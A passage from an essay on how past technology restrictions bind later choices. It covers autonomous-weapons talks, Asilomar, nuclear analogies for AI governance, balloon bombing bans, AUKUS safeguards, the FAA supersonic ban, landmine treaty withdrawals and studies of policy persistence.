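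Russia argued that existing law governs autonomous weapons, and its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Most governments replied that the drafters of the laws of war did not have automated targeting in mind.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement but conceded that people could view it pessimistically. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer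 Robots called the mandate watered down.

The consensus rule, which campaigners blame, is only part of the reason the laser protocol did not lead to a similar agreement on autonomous weapons. The rule let Russia and the United States withhold their agreement without explaining why autonomous weapons differ from lasers. But states also adopted the laser protocol by consensus, including the two that were developing laser weapons. The leading military powers thought they would lose more from restrictions on autonomous weapons than from the laser protocol.

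Løvold concludes that states wanting rules will have to make them outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments did this with landmines in the 1990s, after its members had agreed only to restrict them. The resulting treaty banned landmines completely, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

### Asilomar and its later uses

The 1975 conference on recombinant DNA research at Asilomar, California, has been a more popular precedent than the laser protocol, but people usually cite it for how scientists reached a decision, not for what they decided. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar the following February to work out how to resume the experiments.

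In a summary statement of the conference later that year, Berg and four other organisers wrote that most of the work should go ahead, with safeguards matched to its estimated risk. These included laboratory barriers and the use of bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They said a few experiments should still wait, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They also asked for regular reassessment, because nobody could foresee every experiment scientists would want to do. Asilomar is therefore as much a precedent for lifting a pause as for imposing one, though people who cite it in support of a pause tend not to mention this.

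The organisers deliberately limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. They also gave the public hardly any part in the discussion, and a year later Mayor Vellucci complained that the field did the same.

In 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, another of the 1975 organisers, joined Jennifer Doudna and others in discouraging doctors from editing genes that patients would pass on to their children. Their article, *A prudent path forward for genomic engineering and germline gene modification*, presented Asilomar as a model. But the Asilomar conference had set aside heritable changes to human beings, among other subjects. Only its procedure carried over, in which scientists voluntarily hold back and call a meeting. In the 1970s, federal grant rules had soon backed that procedure. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui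 announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos.

Mirror life more closely resembles the case considered at Asilomar in 1975. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, and human immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create such bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Researchers discussed the matter again at Asilomar in February 2025, at a meeting for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. As in 1975, the worry is that a new organism might escape, and some of the people urging restraint had worked towards making it. But their conclusion is stricter, because they doubt that containment would be good enough, whereas the biologists of 1975 trusted it for most experiments. Part of their concern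 is that somebody might release the bacteria on purpose, and the organisers of 1975 had left deliberate misuse off the agenda.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, borrowed the biologists' venue for a conference on AI, held at Asilomar in January 2017. It published 23 "Asilomar AI Principles", including one that states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The biologists' safeguards were specific enough for funders to enforce through grant rules, but the AI principles were much more general, and no funder had comparable power over the leading AI companies.

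Berg suggested a test for such comparisons in a 2008 essay in *Nature*. He thought the conference had won public trust because the scientists who raised the alarm had the most to gain from carrying on. He advised researchers at publicly funded institutions to act early in any new field, and warned that it would be too late once company scientists dominated the field. AI does badly on this test, while mirror life does fairly well. A defender of the AI comparison could reply that a pause would need few signatures, as it did in 1974, because only a handful of companies train the most powerful models. However, these companies compete for customers and investment, which gives each a stronger reason to carry on than most biologists had.

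### The nuclear analogy and the Baruch Plan

Nuclear weapons are probably the most common comparison in proposals about catastrophic risks from AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from them. The usual justification is that both technologies have civilian and military uses, matter strategically and could do enormous harm. The works also acknowledge large differences. AI is mostly software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and governments have no shared sense of its dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

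The analogy between uranium and advanced computer chips holds only in part. States limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling the materials needed to make them. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments could control chips in a similar way, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. But chips emit no radiation, so they are harder to detect. Once somebody releases a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can also copy them without repeating the training, whereas nobody can copy uranium. Sastry and colleagues therefore adopt the idea of controlling inputs but not the whole system of nuclear safeguards.

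Hatz argues that critics of the nuclear analogy pay too much attention to the differences, because many authors do not use it as a template. Some use it as a warning, which requires less similarity. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He concludes that an AI developer should not rely on secrecy to preserve its lead and put off safety work until just before it builds a powerful system. His argument depends on only one similarity, that valuable secrets leak, so it does not matter that AI is software.

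The most ambitious use of nuclear history as a precedent for AI draws on the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear energy and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, in a 2021 study that Hatz summarises, attribute the plan's failure to growing Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. They still think the plan widened the range of what people can propose for AI, because it shows that a great power once seriously discussed giving up its monopoly on a decisive weapon.

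In 2024 Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly revived the idea of international control from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the American study on which the Baruch Plan was based. They conceded that states would have to give up a good deal of sovereignty and that the idea had no real modern precedent. Citing an old plan makes a radical proposal look less eccentric and provides a worked-out design to start from. But this is evidence only that the plan influenced what scholars write. The people who drafted the 1946 report didn't need a precedent themselves. The shock of the atomic bomb was enough to make governments consider such ideas, and a comparable shock from AI might do the same whether or not anybody remembered 1946.

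A rejected proposal is also a weak precedent in the ordinary sense, because nobody can ask a government to follow a decision it never made. Opponents of international control can cite the same episode as proof that it does not work. In 2025, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded more narrowly that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals will reject any AI proposal that would preserve one country's lead.

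Their study also suggests a way to test which similarities matter. They compared the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and those that already had them agreed not to help others acquire them. Both concerned the same technology and the same two superpowers, so the bomb's destructiveness and physical nature can't explain why the plan failed and the treaty succeeded. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the difference to mutual vulnerability. By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from acquiring the bomb. The researchers doubt that AI will offer a similar basis for agreement until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and see a benefit in restraint.

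One pair of treaties can't prove the point, since much else changed between 1946 and 1968. Still, comparing a success with a failure is more useful than listing what AI and nuclear weapons have in common, because it can help identify which condition made agreement possible. The two CCW conferences allow a similar comparison. Both involved humanitarian concern and the consensus rule, so how much military powers stood to lose more likely explains why only the first produced a ban.

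Another RAND report, Michael Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer found an important difference between governing physical things and governing things that people can copy, such as software. AI depends on both, and the balance may change. As long as training the most capable models takes huge numbers of scarce chips, governments can draw on the history of controlling uranium. If later models need far fewer chips, the failed attempts to restrict the spread of encryption software will become the better guide.

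## Limiting a precedent and reversing a restriction

Officials often worry about how others will use a decision later. Henry Kissinger, for example, feared that giving up synthetic toxins would lead to demands to give up nerve gas. Officials can try to write a decision so that it doesn't spread to other cases or last too long. If a restriction still becomes inconvenient, their successors can repeal it or leave the treaty that contains it. They usually have to give a reason, and that reason can also become a precedent.

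### Ways to confine a decision

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it, so people who want to keep a restriction have to win support for it again. A review clause only requires officials to reconsider the rule, which stays in force if they do nothing. People who want to end the restriction then have to win support for the change, which can take years, as it did for supporters of gene-edited crops in Europe.

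Drafters can also limit a precedent by wording the decision narrowly, as they did with the 1899 ban on gas shells, or by citing several factors jointly. Citing several factors jointly commits their successors to less than citing a single factor would.

A bolder method is to declare that a decision is unique. In *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the presidential election of 2000, the US Supreme Court said that its reasoning applied only to the circumstances before it. Lawyers in later election disputes cited the case anyway. Declaring a decision unique doesn't explain why a similar case should end differently, and the next litigant can still ask the court for a reason.

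A government can limit a precedent more effectively by naming a difference between the cases. When the United States offered India civil nuclear trade in the 2000s, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Pakistan asked for the same. President George W. Bush replied in 2006 that the two countries had different needs and different histories. He was widely understood to mean that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear weapons technology abroad. Pakistan did not get the deal, though China continued to sell it reactors.

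### The five-year ban on bombing from balloons

Russia asked the Hague conference of 1899 to ban dropping explosives from balloons or by similar means. Balloons drifted with the wind, and hardly anybody had tried to bomb with them. When Austria sent small explosive balloons towards Venice in 1849, some blew back over its own troops. The delegates had almost nothing to lose from a ban at the time, but several expected inventors to build steerable aircraft.

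The American military delegate, Captain William Crozier, gave reasons for the ban in his official report, which is quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026). He wrote that balloons "cannot be used with any accuracy", that the people they injured might have nothing to do with the war, and that injuring them would bring the attacker no practical advantage. He also thought the technology would probably improve, so he proposed that the ban last only five years, and the delegates agreed. One early commentator nevertheless wrote that Crozier had tried strenuously to make it permanent. Another counted the Americans among the most active opponents of a permanent ban, which fits Crozier's proposal.

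Better technology could remove Crozier's reason, but not the one given by General den Beer Poortugael, a Dutch delegate. He objected that nobody could guard against attacks from the sky, which made them resemble treachery, and he foresaw aircraft dropping gas on troops. By his reasoning, a steerable airship would be worse than a drifting balloon. The five-year limit therefore suited Crozier's reason much better than den Beer Poortugael's.

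The ban lapsed on 4 September 1905, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. By the second Hague conference in 1907, France led the world in military aviation, Germany had a significant fleet of airships and Russia was building one. Belgium proposed renewing the ban. Papers Past's *The Peace Convention*, a newspaper report from that August, gives the committee's vote as 30 to 5 in favour, with nine abstentions. France and Russia voted against, and Germany would agree only if everyone else did. Of the 44 states, 27 adopted a new declaration. Britain and the United States, which had hardly any military aircraft, were the only great powers to ratify it. Britain did so in November 1909, according to the FCDO's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910).

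If the 1899 ban had been permanent, France and Russia would have had to give notice to leave it. Because it had a sunset clause, they only had to decline to sign again, and nobody could demand that they explain whether Crozier's reason still applied.

That reason could have justified a ban for much longer than five years. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey* includes a newspaper dispatch reporting that a bomb from an Italian airship fell in a street in Zanzour, near Tripoli, killing four people and wounding ten, none of them combatants. Crozier had described this harm, but Italy had not joined the renewal of the ban. The delegates of 1899 could have tied the ban's end to its reason by forbidding such bombing until airmen could hit their targets. Governments would then have had to argue about accuracy before they started bombing, though some would probably have refused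 to make such an open-ended promise.

The ban on gas shells, adopted at the same conference, had no expiry date, so diplomats could still cite it as existing law long after the balloon ban had lapsed. This may help explain why governments built so much more on the gas-shell ban than on the balloon ban.

In 1907 the delegates did agree on one permanent rule. The Hague Regulations already prohibited bombarding undefended towns, and the delegates added the words "by any means whatsoever" to cover attacks from the air. The air powers could accept this because it restricted what they could target but let them keep their aircraft.

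The 1907 declaration also has a sunset clause, under which it lasts until the close of a third peace conference. That conference never met, so the declaration is formally still in force. The US Army's field manual of 1940 called it a rule of "comparatively slight value", and in May 1942 the War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". The declaration did not apply to the war under its own terms anyway, because several of the countries fighting had never joined it.

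The delegates of 1907 made their ban temporary but tied its end to an event instead of a date, and the ban is now well over a century old. Ukraine has sent explosive balloons with satellite-guided triggers into Russia. Neither country is a party to the declaration, but the United States and China are. Ted Richard, the American military lawyer who wrote the Lieber Institute's account, wants the United States to withdraw formally so that it could use similar weapons without appearing to break the law.

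### Australia's submarines and an unused exception

Drafters sometimes write an exception into a permanent rule, and the first state to use it shows others how they might. Australia is in this position because it plans to acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, a pact it announced with Britain and the United States in 2021. No country that has renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty has yet operated a nuclear-powered submarine.

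Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for their nuclear material, so that it can detect any diversion to bombs. Inspectors can't easily do this for fuel inside a submarine on patrol. Article 14 of Australia's safeguards agreement, which follows the IAEA's standard text, therefore lets a state take material out of ordinary safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid. It sets these conditions:

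- The state must tell the IAEA what it intends, confirm that it is not breaking an earlier promise to use the material peacefully, and undertake not to make nuclear explosives from it.
- The state and the IAEA must agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
- The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.
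- Safeguards must resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but it has no say over the military activity itself and no right to secret information about it. No state has ever completed such an arrangement. Canada might have needed one for the nuclear submarines it planned in 1987, but it cancelled them two years later.

Critics mostly worry about imitators. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, said soon after the announcement that he did not expect Australia to build a bomb but feared that other states would use the precedent. A government could remove highly enriched uranium from safeguards by saying it was for a submarine, then put it in a weapon. Inspectors might not find out for some time.

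The AUKUS governments have promised to set a good precedent. In *Australia's naval nuclear propulsion AUKUS update to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024), they said their approach would meet the "highest non-proliferation standard" and that the IAEA could verify at every stage that nobody had diverted material. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, has said that Britain and the United States may transfer nuclear material only after Australia has an Article 14 arrangement. The governments have also said that the reactors will arrive as sealed units, and that Australia will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for the programme.

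A strict arrangement would restrain later states only if they had to match it, and the partners' own legal argument makes it harder to demand that they do. *AUKUS partners' statement to the IAEA Board of Governors, 15 September 2023* (2023) argues that new limits or conditions on the right to use nuclear material for naval propulsion would threaten confidence in the IAEA. *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors March 2025* (2025) likewise describes Article 14 as supporting "the right of states" to naval propulsion. On Schauer's account of giving reasons, this argument covers every country with a standard safeguards agreement. A later government could quote it to claim the exception and treat sealed reactors like Australia's as optional.

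The partners could instead say that Australia deserves the exception because it will neither enrich uranium nor reprocess spent fuel. The IAEA could then cite that recorded difference if a country that made its own fuel asked for the same terms. But the clause contains no such condition, and many governments would object to adding one.

China has led the opposition at the IAEA. In *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors September 2025* (2025), the partners complained that one member state's repeated attempts to put the matter on the agenda falsely implied "an active compliance problem". The Director General will send the finished arrangement to the Board of Governors for "appropriate action", which could mean voting on it or merely taking note of it. A vote would at least let members record that they had accepted the arrangement because of Australia's particular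 commitments.

In June 2026 Australia and the IAEA were still negotiating how to account for the material and inspect the new facilities, so other states have no finished text to copy. No state has yet clearly invoked the exception because Australia did. The Director General has reported separately on Brazil's plans for a nuclear submarine, but Brazil began working on them decades before AUKUS. South Korea is a better candidate. In late 2025 the United States agreed that South Korea could build nuclear-powered submarines, which some South Korean politicians had wanted for years. AUKUS may have made that agreement easier to reach by showing that the United States would help an ally without nuclear weapons acquire such submarines. South Korea would presumably need an arrangement with the IAEA too, and it could then ask for whatever terms Australia had obtained.

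### The American ban on supersonic flight

In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special authorisation. The rule limits speed, but its purpose was to prevent noise. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that merge into two sudden changes of pressure, which people on the ground hear as a loud crack, or sonic boom. The FAA's tests of sonic booms on the public in the 1960s and 1970s provoked a backlash. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers could not identify an acceptable level of exposure, and nobody could monitor or control booms reliably. A speed limit was a crude substitute for a noise limit, but officials could enforce it.

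The officials who imposed the ban in 1973 recorded that they did not object to speed itself. They added that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and that special authorisations would let someone demonstrate this. They had therefore described in advance a kind of flight that their reason for the ban would not cover, and provided a way to test for it. But they did not arrange for the ban to end once an aircraft passed the test.

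Over the next half century the FAA revisited the subject several times without lifting the ban. It asked for information about future supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed noise standards for them in 1990, and withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to take the lead on supersonic standards, and in 2021 the agency simplified applications for test flights.

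Boom Supersonic, an American manufacturer, flew one of these tests on 10 February 2025. It used a technique called Mach cutoff, in which the pilot flies at a speed and altitude where the atmosphere bends the shock waves upwards before they reach the ground. The technique depends on the weather along the route, but NASA had also shown that it could work.

On 6 June 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. PolicyRisk's *US Paves Way for Supersonic Jets to Zoom Over Land Again* gives the deadline as 180 days, which ran out in early December 2025. The FAA did not announce its proposed rule until 30 June 2026. Public comments closed on 17 August, and the ban was still in force when the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the proposal later that month. No final rule had appeared by early December 2026.

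The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the pressure of any boom at ground level. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew until 2003, produced booms of nearly 2 pounds per square foot. The FAA based its figure partly on NASA's measurements of the faint rumble that remains when Mach cutoff works, which NASA compared to background street noise. It also used a 1980 study of the weaker, secondary booms that Concorde caused in New England. Operators would have to convince the FAA that they could stay within the limit, but would not need approval for each flight.

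The FAA has kept closely to the reason it gave in 1973. It writes that the old concerns about booms "remain true today", and it would not make an exception for aircraft that only soften the boom. NASA is testing such an aircraft, the X-59, but the FAA wants more research before it allows any boom above the new limit. The FAA therefore doesn't have to contradict its old findings. Under American law, contradicting them would require a fuller explanation. It only has to show that some flights can now avoid the booms that worried its predecessors.

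In the reason model, the FAA's 1973 decision gave preventing sonic booms on the ground priority over the benefits of fast travel. That priority does not apply to a flight that causes no boom on the ground, so the FAA can allow such a flight without reversing its earlier judgement. It has to repeal the rule only because the rule sets a speed limit.

Commercial interest probably explains the timing better than the science does. In his order, Trump wrote of leading the world in supersonic flight, and the FAA held eight listening sessions with manufacturers and trade associations in August 2025. The original reason for the restriction seems to have had more influence on the form of the new rule, since manufacturers of low-boom aircraft would have gained from a looser limit. But the FAA was relying on more than its own record, because its noise statute requires it to protect the public from sonic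 booms and the president had told it to set an interim noise standard.

A later administration could reverse the new rule, so supporters also want a statute. The U.S. House of Representatives passed *H.R. 3410* (2026) on 24 March 2026. The bill would allow supersonic flight as long as no boom reached the ground, and would require the FAA to issue a noise standard for take-off and landing by April 2027 and review it periodically. If the FAA had had a similar duty since 1973, it would at least have had to say regularly whether its reason still justified a limit on speed.

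### Leaving the landmine treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances. It allows no reservations, but members may withdraw. A withdrawing state must notify all the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice or, if the state is at war at that point, when the war ends.

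On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly (Baltic Sentinel, *Baltic states and Poland withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines*). Finland's government reached the same conclusion two weeks later. When Finland gave notice on 10 July, it cited its defence needs in a "deteriorated security environment" and promised to keep supporting the treaty's humanitarian goals (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025).

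The three Baltic states left the treaty on 27 December 2025. MAG, a charity that clears mines, gave Finland's exit date as 10 January 2026 and Poland's as 20 February. It acknowledged the five countries' legitimate fears of Russia but asked them to keep to the treaty's standards after leaving. Ukraine also announced in 2025 that it intended to leave. According to StratPost's *Finland Exits Ottawa Anti-Landmines Treaty*, it had taken no formal step by the time Finland left, and the rule about states at war would have delayed its exit anyway.

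The demand for a full explanation resembles the duty American courts place on agencies, but it is much weaker because nobody can reject the explanation. It mainly puts a reason on record, where other governments can quote it.

### When the old reason lapses and when another outweighs it

The FAA argues that the reason for the 1973 ban does not apply to certain flights. Finland and its neighbours accept that landmines harm civilians but argue that defence against Russia now matters more.

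| | Supersonic flight | Landmines |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the restriction | Booms disturb people on the ground | Mines kill and injure civilians |
| Reason for lifting it | Some flights cause no boom on the ground | The threat from Russia has grown |
| What would undermine the new reason | Booms above the limit | A smaller threat, or proof that mines add little to defence |

The argument about booms is easier to check than one about a military threat. If airlines cause booms above the limit, microphones can record them, and people who live under the flight path can use the FAA's own figure against the agency. Nobody can measure a military threat in the same way, and governments that judge one have intelligence that outsiders can't see.

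The landmine withdrawals are also harder to describe as distinguishing. The treaty's members had promised to give up mines under any circumstances, which must include dangerous ones, so a greater threat is hard to call a new factor. A defender of the five states could answer that nobody in 1997 had considered the invasion of Ukraine, and that a treaty with an exit clause does not treat its promises as absolute. The second point is a good one, but it shows that the states were entitled to reverse their decision, not that they left it intact. The proposals to allow embryo research beyond 14 days involve a similar reversal.

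When an official lifts a restriction because the original reason for it no longer applies, the restriction still stands wherever that reason does apply. If the official instead says that a stronger reason outweighs the original one, everyone with a comparable reason gains an argument for doing the same. Many governments believe they have a dangerous neighbour. Some, including India and South Korea, stayed out of the landmine treaty partly for that reason, and the five withdrawals make their position look more reasonable than it did in 1997.

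Officials who are tired of a restriction can also falsely claim that the reason for it has lapsed. The public can test that claim only if the original reason was specific. The FAA's reason was sonic booms on the ground, so it could check whether new flights caused them. If the reason had been the public interest, the FAA could have interpreted it to support almost any decision.

### Whether one exit leads to another

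Critics of Finland's decision saw it as part of a series. Amnesty International (2025) noted that it came a few weeks after Lithuania withdrew from another treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Within a year of that withdrawal, all five states had left the landmine treaty.

This sequence is weak evidence that each exit served as a precedent for the next. All five countries border Russia and were reacting to the same war. Four announced their decision together, so none of the four was following the others. Finland acted two weeks later, but its government had already been considering an exit.

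None of them needed a precedent to leave lawfully, because the treaty gives every member that right. More likely, an earlier exit helps by making later ones easier to defend politically. A government that leaves alone attracts all the criticism, whereas a fifth government can point to four respectable democracies that have already left. An exit by an unpopular government helps much less. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no other country did so in the following two decades.

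An open withdrawal has a mixed effect on the restriction. Governments that secretly break a treaty, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons, avoid arguing that the ban is wrong. The five states argued publicly that their security came first, which challenges the ban more directly. But they also gave notice, explained themselves and waited six months for their withdrawals to take effect, so they treated the treaty, which still has about 160 members, as binding until the day they left.

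Rejoining the treaty may be harder than leaving it was. Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) mentions plans to produce mines in Finland and Lithuania. Finland's stated reason for leaving would support rejoining if the threat from Russia receded, but by then Finland may have factories, stockpiles and defence plans that depend on mines. If a country far from Russia left the treaty and quoted Finland's explanation as its own, that would be stronger evidence that the exits had become a precedent.

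## What studies show about the hold of past decisions

Restrictions that last are no easier to interpret than the exits from the landmine treaty. A government may keep a ban on a weapon for fifty years because the ban constrains it, or because it never wanted the weapon.

### Bans that cost little to keep

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states generally keep their treaties because they choose them and rarely negotiate ones they expect to break. They were responding to some legal scholars who had concluded that enforcement hardly matters, since states generally comply even though other states seldom punish those that don't. The paper compares this reasoning to that of a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts. Her own district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, but its orchestras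 make no more mistakes than the other district's, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that orchestras with less rehearsal time tend to pick easier music.

Judging a treaty's compliance record requires knowing how hard the treaty was to keep. Downs and his co-authors call this its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each could gain by cheating on a deal to lower them. Threatening to return to high tariffs for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a threat to end the deal permanently can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. If states can't arrange such punishments, they will sign and comply with shallow treaties.

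Several famous agreements look shallow by this measure. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their land-based intercontinental missile launchers, but the Americans were building none and the Soviets could finish the ones they had started. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that required them. By contrast, the naval treaty that followed the Washington conference of 1921–22 was very ambitious, and its members repeatedly broke its limits on the size of warships. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and Japan cheated systematically and often in secret.

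The argument is hard to refute, which is partly a weakness. The START agreement cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubt that the cut was as deep as it appears, because the Soviet regime that had wanted those warheads was disappearing. They may be right, but a sceptic could explain away any successful treaty by saying that its members had changed their minds, since nobody can observe what they would have done without the treaty.

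Researchers have tried to estimate statistically how much past commitments constrain governments. Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept Article VIII of its rules promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade, and they do restrict them less than other members. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, a 2005 paper by the political scientist Jana von Stein, attributed much of that difference to the conditions that lead countries to sign. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied by comparing signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found that signing had an effect. Specialists disagree even about a promise that dozens of countries have made, so the history of one weapon and a few governments is unlikely to show how much past decisions constrain later ones.

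The objection weakens many of the cases cited as precedents. Richard Nixon gave up toxins his armed forces had no use for, and the delegates of 1899 banned a gas shell that nobody had developed. But Downs and his co-authors measure a restriction's depth against what states were doing or planning when they signed. A restriction that is shallow at that point can become deep later, because technology can change how much a promise restricts, as it did with the 14-day limit on embryo research.

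### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has described a bias in how people remember weapons development. They remember the dangerous weapons that arrived despite attempts to stop them, but largely forget abandoned projects. Even people who come across an abandoned project tend to assume that it would never have worked. Observers may therefore underestimate how often governments hold back.

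Maas has collected dozens of possible cases in which people abandoned a technology or chose not to build it. States have undertaken or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", radioactive material for contaminating an area, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed.

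These examples are good evidence against the view that states always build whatever would be useful in war, but much weaker evidence that past decisions constrain later ones. Maas acknowledges that the motives are often hard to establish and that many projects ended because of cost, political instability or bureaucratic infighting. He finds only a few in which worries about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seem to have been decisive. The death dust case even supports doubts about precedent, because three governments showed restraint without the proposed treaty. If the treaty had succeeded, people would probably now credit it with that restraint.

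One of Maas's older examples concerns a legal decision that was never made. For centuries people in England neglected mechanised sawmills because it was widely but wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. If his account is right, a supposed decision can restrain people as long as they believe in it and nobody checks the record.

Adding more cases to such a list won't show how much a decision matters, because governments that restrict a technology may differ from those that don't in how much they wanted a restriction. It would be better to compare places that wanted a restriction about equally, where something close to chance determined which of them got it.

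### Laws that narrowly passed or failed

If a proposal wins 50.5 per cent of a referendum vote in one American state and a similar one wins 49.5 per cent in another, the two electorates hardly differ in what they want, but only one gets the law. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff used this kind of comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, to study more than 800 state policies put to close referendums since 1900. He compared votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing and traced which policies were in force decades later.

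A century after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had barely failed. Many of the failed policies became law in the first years or decades, and the gap changed little after that. Smaller samples of laws passed by Congress and of referendums abroad showed a similar pattern. The effect was no weaker for policies with large consequences for state budgets, so it isn't confined to minor laws that nobody bothers to repeal.

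Campaigners do try again after a narrow defeat. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) applied the same method to local votes on conserving land in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*. Municipalities where a proposal barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums, on average, than those where one barely passed. But Freitas-Groff's figures suggest that campaigners often give up before they win, so the original vote can still make a difference in the long run.

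Freitas-Groff's data are strong evidence that a decision can outlast the circumstances that produced it, and they largely avoid the selection objection. They are not evidence that anyone is following precedent. The explanation that best fits the data is that interest in an issue fades after the vote, and people can't follow a precedent they have stopped thinking about. Freitas-Groff found no sign that voters changed their minds to agree with a law or that laws created their own support.

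Inattention can preserve an existing ban, but it can't extend the ban to a new technology or keep a law with a sunset clause from expiring. Policies that affected more people directly, or received more news coverage before the vote, were somewhat less persistent. A ban on a technology that is becoming profitable is unlikely to escape attention for long, so the gap of about 40 percentage points is probably too high an estimate for such a ban.

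### Nuclear weapons in history and in surveys

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this. For about ten years the United States had either a nuclear monopoly or an overwhelming advantage. It later used no nuclear weapons in Vietnam, where it dropped conventional bombs equivalent to dozens of Hiroshima bombs, or in its two wars against Iraq. Britain didn't use them in the Falklands either. Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a taboo, which she says works through leaders' consciences and through opinion at home and abroad.

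The norm against using nuclear weapons has lasted more than eighty years without a founding treaty for later diplomats to quote. The ban on poison gas did begin with a treaty, so its long life may owe less to that text than it seems. A sceptic might object that the guerrilla war in Vietnam's jungles offered few good targets for nuclear weapons. Tannenwald's best reply is that officials privately spoke of nuclear use as something they could not do, not just something that would not work.

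In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) looked for the nuclear taboo among ordinary Americans. They wanted to separate three grounds for refusing to use the bomb. People who feel a taboo would refuse whatever the military advantage. People worried about precedent would refuse because other countries might copy the United States. People who care only about immediate results would choose whichever weapon works better.

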